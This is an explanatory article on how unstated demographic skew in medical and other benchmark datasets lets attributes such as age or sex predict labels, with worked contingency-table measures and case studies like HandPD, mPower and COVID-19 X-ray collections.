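# Unstated demographic skew in benchmark datasets: how it produces spurious predictive signal and how it is detected

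## What it means for the make-up of a dataset to predict its labels

A benchmark dataset is a collection of examples with known answers, on which researchers train and score machine-learning models. Many of these datasets contain data from people, such as voice recordings, X-rays, biographies and clinical notes. Each example then carries traces of the person's attributes, such as age, sex, handedness or native language. The answer the model has to give, such as "has Parkinson's disease", is called the label. An attribute that has nothing to do with the task may still correlate with the label because of who ended up in the dataset. A model that recognises the attribute will then score well, which will look like evidence of a skill it may not have.

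An invented example shows how large the effect can be. To detect a lung disease from the voice, researchers record 100 people who have it (the cases) and 100 who do not (the controls). Eighty of the cases are old, compared with 20 of the controls.

| | Old | Young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Controls | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Counts in this layout form a contingency table, and statisticians summarise the association in it with measures such as chi-squared and Cramér's V. A simpler check is to see how well age alone predicts the label. The rule "old means ill" is right about the 80 old cases and the 80 young controls, so it scores 160 out of 200, or 80%, without using any information about lungs. If the researchers match the ages by keeping 20 old and 20 young people from each group, the same rule is right about 20 old cases and 20 young controls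 out of 80 people, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

The example is a case-control dataset, for which researchers recruit people who already have the diagnosis and, separately, people who do not. In a cohort study, they would draw a sample from a population and then find out who is ill. *A Seamless Design* notes that a case-control study can use a small sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, but that such studies often overestimate accuracy because the cases or controls may be more extreme than the people a clinic normally sees. Separate recruitment can also produce a difference in age between the groups, which is a separate problem from a difference in severity.

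Medical studies often report AUC (or AUROC) instead of plain accuracy. It is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented dataset has 100 × 100 = 10,000 case-control pairs. The case is old and the control young in 6,400 of them, the reverse holds in 400, and the remaining 3,200 are ties, which count half. Age alone therefore has an AUC of (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. Real datasets can look similar. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) analyzes 30 cases and 37 controls from a Swedish set of voice recordings for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Ranking people by age, without using the recordings, puts the case ahead in 752 of the 1,110 pairs, for an AUC of 0.677.

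### Three conditions for a spurious signal

For an attribute to produce a misleading score, three things have to hold:

1. The attribute goes with the label in the sample.
2. A model can read the attribute from the input.
3. The association is absent, or different, where people will use the model.

Some arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *p* be the share of old people among the cases, *q* the share among the controls, and *r* the chance that a model reads a person's age group correctly from the recording. Suppose the model knows nothing else and calls a person ill whenever it takes them for old. Its accuracy, averaged over cases and controls, is then

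½ + ½ (2*r* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and a model that always identifies the age group correctly (*r* = 1), this gives the 80% from above. If the researchers had recruited the same proportion of old people in both groups, *p* − *q* would be zero and the score would be 50%. If the recordings contained no information about age, *r* would be 0.5 and the score would again be 50%, however skewed the sample. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a model that identifies the age group correctly 70% of the time falls in between, at 62%.

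The same formula applies at the clinic, with the clinic's own *p* and *q*. If old people are equally common among the ill and the healthy there, the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. If the proportions are reversed, it falls to 20%. But if the clinic's patients also split 80 to 20, accuracy stays at 80%, and the benchmark score is a correct estimate of it.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures the two conditions that can be checked inside a dataset. The first, "utility", is the association between attribute and label. It is defined through mutual information, MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the drop in uncertainty about the label Y once the attribute A is known. In the invented example the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. (The paper's figures include an adjustment for chance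 and are not directly comparable.) The second, "detectability", is how well the attribute can be read from the input. An attribute is a risk only if it has both. In a public collection of 25,331 skin images, a network could partly recover the patient's skin colour (detectability 0.424), but skin colour had a utility of 0.000 for telling malignant from benign lesions. Age had the highest utility of the patients' own characteristics, at 0.035, and the lowest detectability of anything tested, at 0.112.

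How easily a model can detect an attribute depends heavily on the kind of data. A trained network represents each input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Using embeddings of 1,024 numbers from *VoxKnesset* (2026), a dataset of Hebrew parliamentary speech, a simple linear classifier identified the speaker's gender correctly 99.9% of the time. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found that networks could identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.98, but from photographs of the retina with an AUC of only 0.642.

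Another experiment by Jones and Glocker bears on whether readability matters. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy in the training set, which tied group membership to the label. They then tested the models on clean data. Accuracy dropped significantly only in combinations where a network could identify the group with an AUC of 0.9 or more. With less readable attributes, the models mostly could not treat the groups differently, and the relabelling did little damage. The threshold probably depends on how much of the data is relabelled, but the direction of the effect matches the formula.

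Writers disagree about whether a correlation in a dataset can be confounding or spurious if it also holds in the population where the model will be used. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target in the sample does not represent the population of interest. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation holds in the world and not just in the sample.

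There is a good argument for the narrower definition. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that a purely predictive tool does not need to adjust for confounding, since an association can be useful without being causal. Jones and Glocker prove that when training and test data come from the same distribution, a method cannot remove attribute information that an ordinary model would have used without also losing information about the label. Removing that information can help only if it will no longer predict the label where the model is used.

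The broader definition is still useful. If old age is associated with the disease at the clinic, the voice model works there, but the doctor could have asked the patient's age instead of recording their voice. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (2022) makes a similar point about Alzheimer's disease, where age is relevant to the diagnosis and the open question is whether a brain scan adds anything beyond it. The condition on the place of use therefore determines whether a model will fail there, but not whether its benchmark score is evidence that the voice or the scan carries signs of disease.

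A shortcut is a confound that a trained model uses. The terms differ because a dataset can contain a confound that a particular model ignores.

### Why a random split hides the fault

Researchers usually guard against inflated scores by training a model on part of the data and testing it on the people held back. This guards against memorising but not against skew, because a random split leaves about the same skew in both parts. If the invented dataset is split at random into halves, the test half will contain about 40 old cases, 10 young cases, 10 old controls and 40 young controls. The rule "old means ill" classifies 80 of these 100 people correctly. Repeating the split many times, as in cross-validation, gives 80% on average. Collecting more people in the same way only narrows the error bars around the 80%.

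Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes the same problem with sex in place of age. Most of the cases are men, most of the controls are women, and the features carry information about sex but not disease. The classifier scores very well on every split of the sample but fails in the general population, where the disease is equally common in both sexes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that the validation data used to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so performance stays high during model selection too.

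A pneumonia benchmark of children's chest X-rays illustrates this, although the confound is a property of the files and not of the children. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on file properties such as size, image dimensions and compression settings, without any pixel data. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on ill and healthy children) was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496, about chance level, on the official test set supplied separately by the dataset's publishers. A network could partly distinguish the official test set from the training pool (AUC 0.697), but could hardly tell apart the two parts of the researchers' own split of the pool (0.542). Pooling all the images and splitting them afresh could therefore have kept the file shortcut in both parts and hidden the drop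 in accuracy. Vangala and colleagues could not determine why the official set differs, because the released metadata do not describe how the images were acquired and selected.

A separately collected test set is better than a random split, but it can share the distortion of the original dataset. Dockès and colleagues observe that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be hard to recruit everywhere. The sure way to expose a shortcut is to deliberately change the association between the demographic trait and the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does this for a task that classifies short biographies into two occupations. In the version of the test set that follows the training data, one occupation has 276 men and 15 women, and the other has 15 men and 276 women. A model that used only gender would score 95%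 on this version, about 50% on a balanced version and about 5% on a reversed one.

### Three faults that go by the name of dataset bias

Confounding is easy to confuse with under-representation, where a dataset has too few people from some group, and with a subgroup gap, where a model is less accurate for one group than for another, because people call all three "dataset bias". The three can occur together, but any one can occur alone.

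Suppose the voice researchers had recruited 10 old and 90 young people in both the ill and the healthy group. Old people would be scarce, but age would not predict the label, so the rule "old means ill, young means healthy" would be right only 50% of the time. If the disease sounds the same at every age, the model may also do equally well for old and young people. Public medical imaging data have a similar shortage of children, who make up less than 1% of the data according to *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*.

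Or suppose they had recruited 50 old and 50 young people for each label, and the model was 90% accurate for the young and 70% for the old because older voices are noisier. Both age groups are equally represented and age does not predict the label, but accuracy still differs by age. Something like this may occur in skin images. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports that performance declines for older patients even with balanced sampling. The paper suggests age-related shortcuts as a likely cause but acknowledges that skin conditions may themselves differ with age, so it is not a clear example.

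The original 80/20 dataset has confounding and neither of the other faults. It contains 100 old and 100 young people, and "old means ill" is right about 80 of each. An audit that only counted the people in each age group and compared accuracy between groups would therefore pass it. Finding the fault requires looking at age and label together. The rule identifies every ill old person and misses every ill young person, and all of its false alarms are about old people. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) describes this mixture of over- and under-diagnosis as the typical harm of age-linked shortcuts in medical imaging. *The Venus score*, a checklist for biomedical datasets, lists the number of people in each group and the joint distribution of group and target variable as separate items to document for the same reason.

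Real benchmarks can also have one type of skew without the other. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts twelve datasets by type of skew. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, has a spurious correlation but no marked shortage of indoor or outdoor scenes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that 88% of the cats in the MetaShift training set are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, has an imbalance of attributes without the spurious correlation. The distinction matters in practice because Yang and colleagues, after training more than 10,000 models, found that existing correction methods help with some types of skew and not with others.

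### What "unstated" covers

Anyone can see the skew in the invented example because the table gives the ages. A benchmark's users may lack such a table because nobody recorded the attribute, because the collectors recorded it but did not publish it, or because they published it but nobody compared it with the label.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether demographic information was never recorded or was recorded but not published. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers, found that only 43 reported any participant demographics and 122 did not even give the number of participants. In public gene-expression studies, according to *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies*, the availability of patients' sex ranged from 75.9% for cardiovascular disease to 10.8% for multiple sclerosis. Some of these omissions are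 deliberate and defensible, since demographic details can identify people. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets* therefore recommends that documentation distinguish between variables that were not collected, those that the collectors hold back, and those that they left out for ethical reasons.

A demographic skew can go unnoticed even when the demographic data are published, as happened with the Swedish COPD recordings. The released data include every participant's age, and the original publication describes cases and controls as matched, with mean ages of 72.04 and 72.13 years. Kafentzis and Arvaniti recalculated the averages and found that the cases were 7.7 years older than the controls when each person was counted once, but 2.1 years younger when each recording was counted. One 80-year-old control had supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings, which raised the controls' per-recording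 average. The published averages are close to the per-recording figures, so the original team most likely averaged over recordings instead of people.

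## How a skew enters a collection and goes unrecorded

Age gaps like the one in the Swedish recordings usually start with practical decisions about whom to recruit, whom to turn away and which existing data to reuse. The people making these decisions may not be thinking about age or sex, so they may not record how their choices affect either.

### Recruiting cases and controls in different places

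Healthy people are harder to find in a clinic than patients, so researchers often look for controls elsewhere, and the people who accompany patients are a convenient choice. *Multi-Dimensional, Short-Timescale Quantification of Parkinson's Disease and Essential Tremor Motor Dysfunction* describes a study at Rhode Island Hospital that recruited patients from the movement disorders clinic and often used their spouses or partners as controls. The paper describes the controls as approximately age-matched, but their average age was 58, compared with 70 for the patients with Parkinson's disease.

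Recruiting patients' spouses as controls can also create a sex imbalance, since a mostly male group of patients will bring a mostly female group of controls. The sexes can be unbalanced even when the ages match well. In *Objective and automatic classification of Parkinson disease with Leap Motion controller*, a small study of hand movements at a hospital in Pisa, the patients averaged 68.8 years and the controls 70.2, but 11 of the 16 patients were men, compared with 2 of the 12 controls. Predicting that every man is ill and every woman is healthy would correctly classify 21 of these 28 people, or 75%.

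Choosing the controls after the patients can reduce demographic skew between the two groups. For *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease*, researchers in Spain recruited 30 patients through a regional patients' association and then selected 30 healthy people of roughly the same sex and age. The patients included 24 men and the controls 26, so a rule that labeled every man a patient and every woman a control would be right about only 28 of the 60 people.

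### Excluding people, evenly or unevenly

Brain-imaging researchers often leave out people who are left-handed or ambidextrous. The left hemisphere dominates language in almost all right-handers, but not in about 30% of other people. In *A sinister subject*, Bailey and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 recent neuroimaging articles. They found handedness data for over 30,000 participants, of whom only 3% to 4% were not right-handed, compared with roughly 10% of the population. Little more than half of the studies reported handedness, and fewer than one in five of those included anyone who was not right-handed (Warren, 2019, *Left-handed people are being unnecessarily excluded from neuroimaging research, study finds*).

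Excluding non-right-handers would only lower the share of people with the unusual arrangement from 6.6% to 4%, because about 4% of right-handers also have it. The 6.6% figure assumes a sample with the normal 10% of non-right-handers, 30% of whom have the arrangement (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%).

Such a rule creates a confound if it applies to only one group. Suppose a study compares 100 patients with 100 controls and excludes left-handers from both groups. The results may not hold for left-handed people, but handedness cannot help a model predict the diagnosis, because everyone in the study has the same handedness. Suppose instead that the researchers apply the rule only to the controls, because patients are scarce. About 10 patients and no controls will be left-handed. A model that labels left-handers ill and right-handers healthy will be correct for about 110 of the 200 people, or 55%.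 The gain over chance is small because left-handedness is rare, but a model can combine handedness with other cues.

Some indirect evidence suggests uneven exclusion. Warren reports that studies of clinical groups were more likely to include non-right-handers than studies of healthy people were, perhaps because patients are harder to recruit. This difference is between studies, not between the cases and controls of a single study, but it would become a confound if someone pooled patients' scans from clinical studies with healthy people's scans from other studies.

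Health requirements can have the same effect. *Evaluation of smartphone-based testing to generate exploratory outcome measures* compares patients from a Parkinson's drug trial with 35 people from a Swiss registry of healthy volunteers. The groups matched on age and sex, but the controls also had to be free of cardiovascular, neurological and psychiatric conditions. Unless the trial screened its patients for heart disease and psychiatric illness in the same way, those conditions will be more common among the patients, and a phone-based movement test might detect some of them. The Pisa study avoided this by excluding anyone with another disease that could affect the task.

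### Letting volunteers enrol themselves

mPower, a Parkinson's study launched in 2015, was open to any adult in the United States who could download an iPhone app and pass a short quiz about the study. Participants reported for themselves whether they had a diagnosis. Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity*, used its recordings of people walking and standing for a public competition, and published the demographics of each group:

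| | Patients, training | Controls, training | Patients, test | Controls, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 660 | 2,155 | 614 | 1,370 |
| Mean age | 60.6 | 34.7 | 60.4 | 34.9 |
| Men | 66.5% | 81.4% | 61.4% | 78.2% |

The healthy people who chose to install the app were mostly young men. If the ages in each training group were roughly normally distributed, a random patient would be older than a random control about 93% of the time. The test set had almost the same age gap, so a model that relied on age would have done well on it too. The organisers therefore scored the entries against age-matched controls.

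Studies of this kind also tend to have incomplete records. Bot and colleagues (2016), in *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit*, list 6,805 people who filled in the demographic survey and 8,003 who did the finger-tapping task, so at least 1,198 of those who did the task have no survey data on age or sex. According to *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent*, the mPower study counted people who declined to answer as controls, so some control labels may also be wrong. Researchers still use the dataset. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that failure to account for age, sex and other illnesses can substantially distort classification results on mPower.

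Self-selection is harder to correct when the decision to take part depends on something closely related to the label. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, collected recordings from 67,842 volunteers in the United Kingdom, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. Many came through the national testing programme, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the participants, but Coppock and colleagues estimated that it would be 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2% infected.

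Part of that difference arises because infected people make up more of the study's sample, which by itself raises a correlation of this kind. In one of the paper's scenarios, 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. The correlation is then about 0.15 if 2% of people are infected, and about 0.45 if 35% are, as in the study. Selective enrolment could account for the rest of the difference. The effect on the benchmark score was large in any case. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split, but 0.619 on infected and uninfected people matched on age, gender and symptoms.

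### Merging sources

The most extreme skew arises when all the cases come from one source and all the controls from another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few chest X-rays of infected people and needed images of healthy lungs and other pneumonias for comparison. Many used a collection of 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) traced this collection into two merged ones, the Kaggle COVID-19 Radiography Database and one from V7 Darwin. Both took COVID-19 cases from a public collection in which the youngest patient of known age was 20 and the mean age was 54.

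*Tiled sparse coding in eigenspaces for the COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) combined similar sources and stated the ages. Its 1,583 normal images and 4,273 pneumonia images came from children, and its 576 COVID-19 images came from adults. A model using only age could separate COVID-19 from everything else as accurately as it could tell an adult's chest from a small child's. In the accuracy formula for the invented voice study, this is the case *p* − *q* = 1, where accuracy equals *r*, the chance of reading the age group correctly.

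A model can probably tell children's X-rays from adults' easily. In June 2020, *COVID-CXNet* warned of a "pediatric bias" in COVID-19 models because children's lungs have a different anatomy. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* notes that hospitals also usually X-ray children with less radiation, which could give a model a second cue.

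The practice continued after the warning. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, examined 201 peer-reviewed papers from a search running to March 2021. About 60% of the papers used a pre-pandemic dataset, most commonly as a source of controls. The Guangzhou collection was the most widely used of these datasets.

Merged sources differ in many ways besides age, so it is difficult to tell how much of any model's accuracy came from age. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on COVID-19 images from the same public collection, but took their negative images from a US hospital instead of Guangzhou. The networks still lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. They had relied partly on the letters that mark left and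 right on an X-ray and on how the patient was positioned. Child controls add age to these confounds, and all of them can correlate almost perfectly with the label in the merged dataset. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that they knew of no method that could correct a model trained only on adult cases and child controls.

### Losing the record in a re-release

The original publication of the Guangzhou images gave the patients' age range, but the dataset's only metadata for individual patients was the diagnosis. Anyone who used the images without reading the publication could miss that they showed children. On the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, the collection appeared as "Chest X-Ray Images (Pneumonia)". *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) lists three other common names: the "Kaggle Dataset", the "Paul Mooney Dataset"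 and the "Kermany Dataset". None of these names indicates that the patients were children. The merged Radiography Database then recorded only each image's source and its label (COVID-19, normal or viral pneumonia).

Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call such compilations "remix" datasets and found them in about a third of the papers. Losing track of sources causes other errors too. One team trained a model on a large public collection and validated it on a German one that the first already contained.

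MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, lost its writers' identities in a similar way. In the late 1980s, the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help create a dataset for comparing systems that read handwritten forms. NIST collected samples from thousands of the bureau's field staff and, as a harder test, from 500 Maryland high-school students. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) reports that the students' digits proved significantly harder in an evaluation of 46 classifiers, although NIST had also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms. MNIST's creators therefore put about equal numbers of digits from each group into both the training and test sets. They kept each writer's digits within a single set but released the images without identifying the writers.

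In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST digits to their writers by reconstructing how the images had been made. They started from a two-paragraph description published in 1994 and processed the original NIST images. Many digits look alike, so they compared fine details such as the grey pixels along stroke edges. A few reliable matches helped them correct their cropping and resampling, which produced more matches, until they could trace each MNIST digit to its source. The standard test set contains 5,001 digits by high-school students followed by 4,999 by only 48 census employees. The employees' digits are very clean and account for little of the total error.

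NIST had asked every writer for 13 copies of each digit, so knowing that a student wrote a digit barely helps in guessing which digit it is, and the missing information did not hide a confound in this case. But for more than twenty years, users could not see that MNIST's single error rate was an average over an easy group and a hard one. Wagstaff writes that it is still unknown whether some writers or collection methods produced harder digits, although researchers now have the data to investigate this.

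### Estimating attributes afterwards or publishing them at the start

Few datasets have an archive like NIST's. Without one, missing attributes can be estimated from the data, as Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) did in *Female, white, 27?* for a group of facial-expression datasets. Only one of these included the age, gender and ethnicity of each person, and five others gave no more than an age range. Four people estimated the missing attributes by looking at the videos or images.

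Pahl and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all the data it was 0.99 for gender, 0.85 for age and 0.75 for ethnicity. Within single datasets it fell as low as 0.34 for age and 0.36 for ethnicity. The low values for age arise partly because alpha gives small disagreements more weight when everyone is about the same age. The age estimates can therefore separate young adults from old ones, but they are much less reliable for ranking students by age. All the estimates reflect how people looked to the raters, which may differ from how those people would describe themselves.

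The combined data contain 526 people, and 71% of the frames show someone between 20 and 30. Counting frames instead of people can mislead, as counting recordings did in the Swedish data. A peak at age 19, for example, comes mainly from one long video of one woman. Many of the older people come from a single dataset of patients with shoulder pain, so pooling the datasets risks tying age to expressions of pain. Pahl and colleagues found that two existing recognition systems worked best for people under 34 and much worse for older people, though the low quality of the shoulder-pain videos may explain part of that decline.

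TIMIT, a collection of American English speech first released in 1988, came with demographic information about its speakers from the start. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces its table of speakers by sex and race. Of the 630 speakers, 578 were white and 26 were Black, 11 of them women. About 70% of all speakers were men. The documentation also gives each speaker's dialect region. According to the documentation, most speakers worked for Texas Instruments, and the creators recorded a few people with foreign accents or speech and hearing abnormalities but left them off the published disc.

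The published table let anyone see, before training a model, that TIMIT contained very little speech from Black women. Publishing it did not make the sample more representative, and according to the chapter, early speech recognition systems had significant demographic and racial biases.

### Documentation standards and compliance

Several checklists now have items for this kind of information. For their 2021 review of COVID-19 X-ray datasets, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues adapted two: CHARMS, which reviewers use to extract information from studies of prediction models, and BIAS, which covers competitions in biomedical image analysis. Together, the adapted checklists cover where the data came from, how the collectors recruited participants, whom they included and excluded, how they assigned labels, and which values are missing. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues also advise anyone who combines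 datasets to work from the primary sources, list the images taken from each, and explain why the people in those images belong in the study.

Only 9 of more than a hundred datasets qualified for a detailed assessment. The review also excluded copies, merged collections and datasets without any COVID-19 cases, so this count is only a rough measure of compliance. Researchers rarely used the nine that qualified, which is a clearer sign of trouble. Only one was mentioned more than twice in the 201 papers, and it was the least well documented of the nine. Timing may be part of the reason, since the earliest mention of any of them dates from November 2020. The review of mental health prediction showed that poor reporting also occurs outside pandemic research.

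Such documentation reveals a confound only if it gives figures separately for each label, as the Venus score specifies. A single average age for everyone in mPower would have hidden the 26-year gap between patients and controls.

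## Reading a confound from a contingency table

When a dataset's documentation gives separate demographic figures for each label, anyone can use a few counts to calculate how well an attribute predicts the label, without access to the recordings or images. HandPD, a set of drawings for training models to recognise Parkinson's disease, is a convenient example because its creators published the sex, handedness and age of the people with and without the disease.

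Researchers at a medical school in Botucatu, Brazil, asked 74 patients and 18 healthy controls to trace four spirals and four meanders (winding lines) printed on a form. *A new computer vision-based approach to aid the diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2016) reports that 59 of the patients and 6 of the controls were men. The dataset's download page, São Paulo State University's *Welcome to the HandPD dataset*, gives the same totals for patients and controls. Checking that such counts add up can catch errors introduced when later papers copy them. *A quantum–classical dual-track deep learning network for explainable Parkinson’s disease classification* (Jenish, Pethkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct counts in its text, but its summary table lists 60 men and 27 women, a total of 87 people instead of 92.

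### From counts to measures of association

The calculation starts from what the table would look like if sex and diagnosis were unrelated. The expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of people. Men make up 65 of the 92 people, so 74 patients should include 74 × 65 / 92 = 52.3 men. The expected counts are in brackets:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
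| Patients | 59 (52.3) | 15 (21.7) | 74 |
| Controls | 6 (12.7) | 12 (5.3) | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 27 | 92 |

Every cell is 6.7 people away from its expected count. Chi-squared squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. With *O* for observed and *E* for expected counts,

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* = 0.86 + 2.08 + 3.55 + 8.54 = 15.0.

More than half of the total comes from the cell for women in the control group. If sex and diagnosis were unrelated, a total of 15.0 or more would occur in about 1 in 10,000 samples (p ≈ 0.0001).

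Chi-squared grows with the size of the dataset. Doubling every count in the table would double it, although the proportions would stay the same. Cramér's V removes this dependence:

V = √(χ² / (*N* × (*m* − 1))),

where *N* is the number of people and *m* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For a table with two of each, *m* − 1 is 1, so V = √(15.0 / 92) = 0.40.

The odds ratio is easier to picture. HandPD has 59 / 6 = 9.8 patients for every control among the men and 15 / 12 = 1.25 among the women. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.9, where 1 would mean no association. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few controls, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 24. The odds ratio also doesn't reflect how common the attribute is. In the earlier example of a study that excluded left-handers only from its controls, the odds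 ratio is infinite, but a rule based on handedness classifies only 55% of people correctly.

Mutual information, the basis of Drenkow and colleagues' "utility" measure, can be calculated from the same counts. Without knowing a person's sex, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.713 bits, less than the 1 bit of a coin toss because most people in HandPD are patients. The uncertainty is 0.444 bits for men and 0.991 bits for women, and the average weighted by the 65 men and 27 women is 0.605 bits. Knowing a person's sex therefore removes 0.108 bits on average, or about 15% of the uncertainty.

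For judging a benchmark, AUC is the most useful of these measures because it is in the same units as the models' published scores. Of the 1,332 patient-control pairs, the rule "men are ill" ranks 59 × 12 = 708 correctly and 15 × 6 = 90 the wrong way round. With half of the 534 ties added, the AUC is (708 + 267) / 1,332 = 0.73. (Dividing 708 by 90 gives the odds ratio again.)

For any yes/no attribute there is a shortcut to the same answer. Sensitivity is the share of cases that a rule identifies correctly, and specificity is the share of controls. Writing them as *s* and *t*, the rule ranks a fraction *st* of the pairs correctly and ties on *s*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)*t*, so

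AUC = *st* + ½[*s*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)*t*] = ½(*s* + *t*).

The rule "men are ill" has a sensitivity of 59 / 74 = 79.7% and a specificity of 12 / 18 = 66.7%, with a mean of 73.2%. An AUC below 0.5 means only that the rule's predictions should be reversed.

Handedness gives a very different result. Of the patients, 69 were right-handed and 5 left-handed. Of the controls, 16 were right-handed and 2 left-handed.

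| | Handedness | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| Cramér's V | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Odds ratio | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Recognising a person's sex could improve a model's predictions on HandPD a lot, while recognising left-handers, even perfectly, would improve them almost not at all.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Plain accuracy would not have revealed the confound. Calling every man ill and every woman healthy is correct for 59 + 12 = 71 of the 92 people (77%), while calling everybody ill is correct for all 74 patients (80%). No rule based on sex can do better, because patients outnumber controls even among the women, by 15 to 12, so the best guess for both sexes is "ill". Anyone who checked whether sex improves accuracy over calling everybody ill would find no improvement and might conclude that the dataset was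 sound.

The same thing happened to one of Pereira and colleagues' models. In repeated tests on spirals, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) recognised 98.65% of the patients' drawings but only 1.67% of the controls'. Its accuracy was still about 80%, because most of the drawings came from patients and it had learned little more than to answer "patient". Pereira and colleagues were not misled, because their overall score gives both groups equal weight, and on that score the model got 50.2%, which is about chance level.

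The paper's best model, which used the meanders, scored 66.7%. Predicting Parkinson's disease from sex alone scores 73.2% on the same measure. The comparison slightly favours the sex rule, which was chosen and scored on the same 92 people, while the model was scored on drawings held back from training. The advantage is small because there were only two rules to choose from, one predicting the disease for men and the other for women. The model's score is therefore weak evidence that the drawings reveal Parkinson's disease, since a model could have scored higher by recognising only sex. The comparison does not show that this model recognised sex from the drawings.

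Age is another confound. The patients averaged 58.75 years old and the controls 44.22, a gap of about 14.5 years. Pereira and colleagues nevertheless describe the dataset as "not age-biased" and mention a 38-year-old patient as a sign of its variety, but one young patient does little to reduce that gap.

The statistics from a contingency table for age would depend on how the ages were divided into bands, so it is better to rank people by exact age and calculate the AUC. If only averages and standard deviations are available, one can estimate the AUC by assuming that ages are normally distributed in each group. In HandPD, the average ages of patients and controls differ by 14.53 years, and the standard deviations are 7.51 years for patients and 16.53 for controls. Dividing 14.53 by √(7.51² + 16.53²) gives 0.80, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. Age therefore probably predicts the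 diagnosis in HandPD somewhat better than sex does.

The same Brazilian group later released NewHandPD, with 31 patients and 35 controls. This evened out the size of the two groups and reduced the difference in sex, but the age gap remained. Batri, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding basal ganglia motor circuit dysfunction from handwriting*, give the figures:

| NewHandPD | Patients | Controls | AUC of the attribute alone |
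|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 21 / 10 | 18 / 17 | 0.58 |
| Right- / left-handed | 29 / 2 | 30 / 5 | 0.54 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 57.83 (7.85) | 44.05 (14.88) | about 0.79 |

(The AUCs follow from the counts and averages. The download page's image counts imply one more man and one fewer woman, which would barely change them.)

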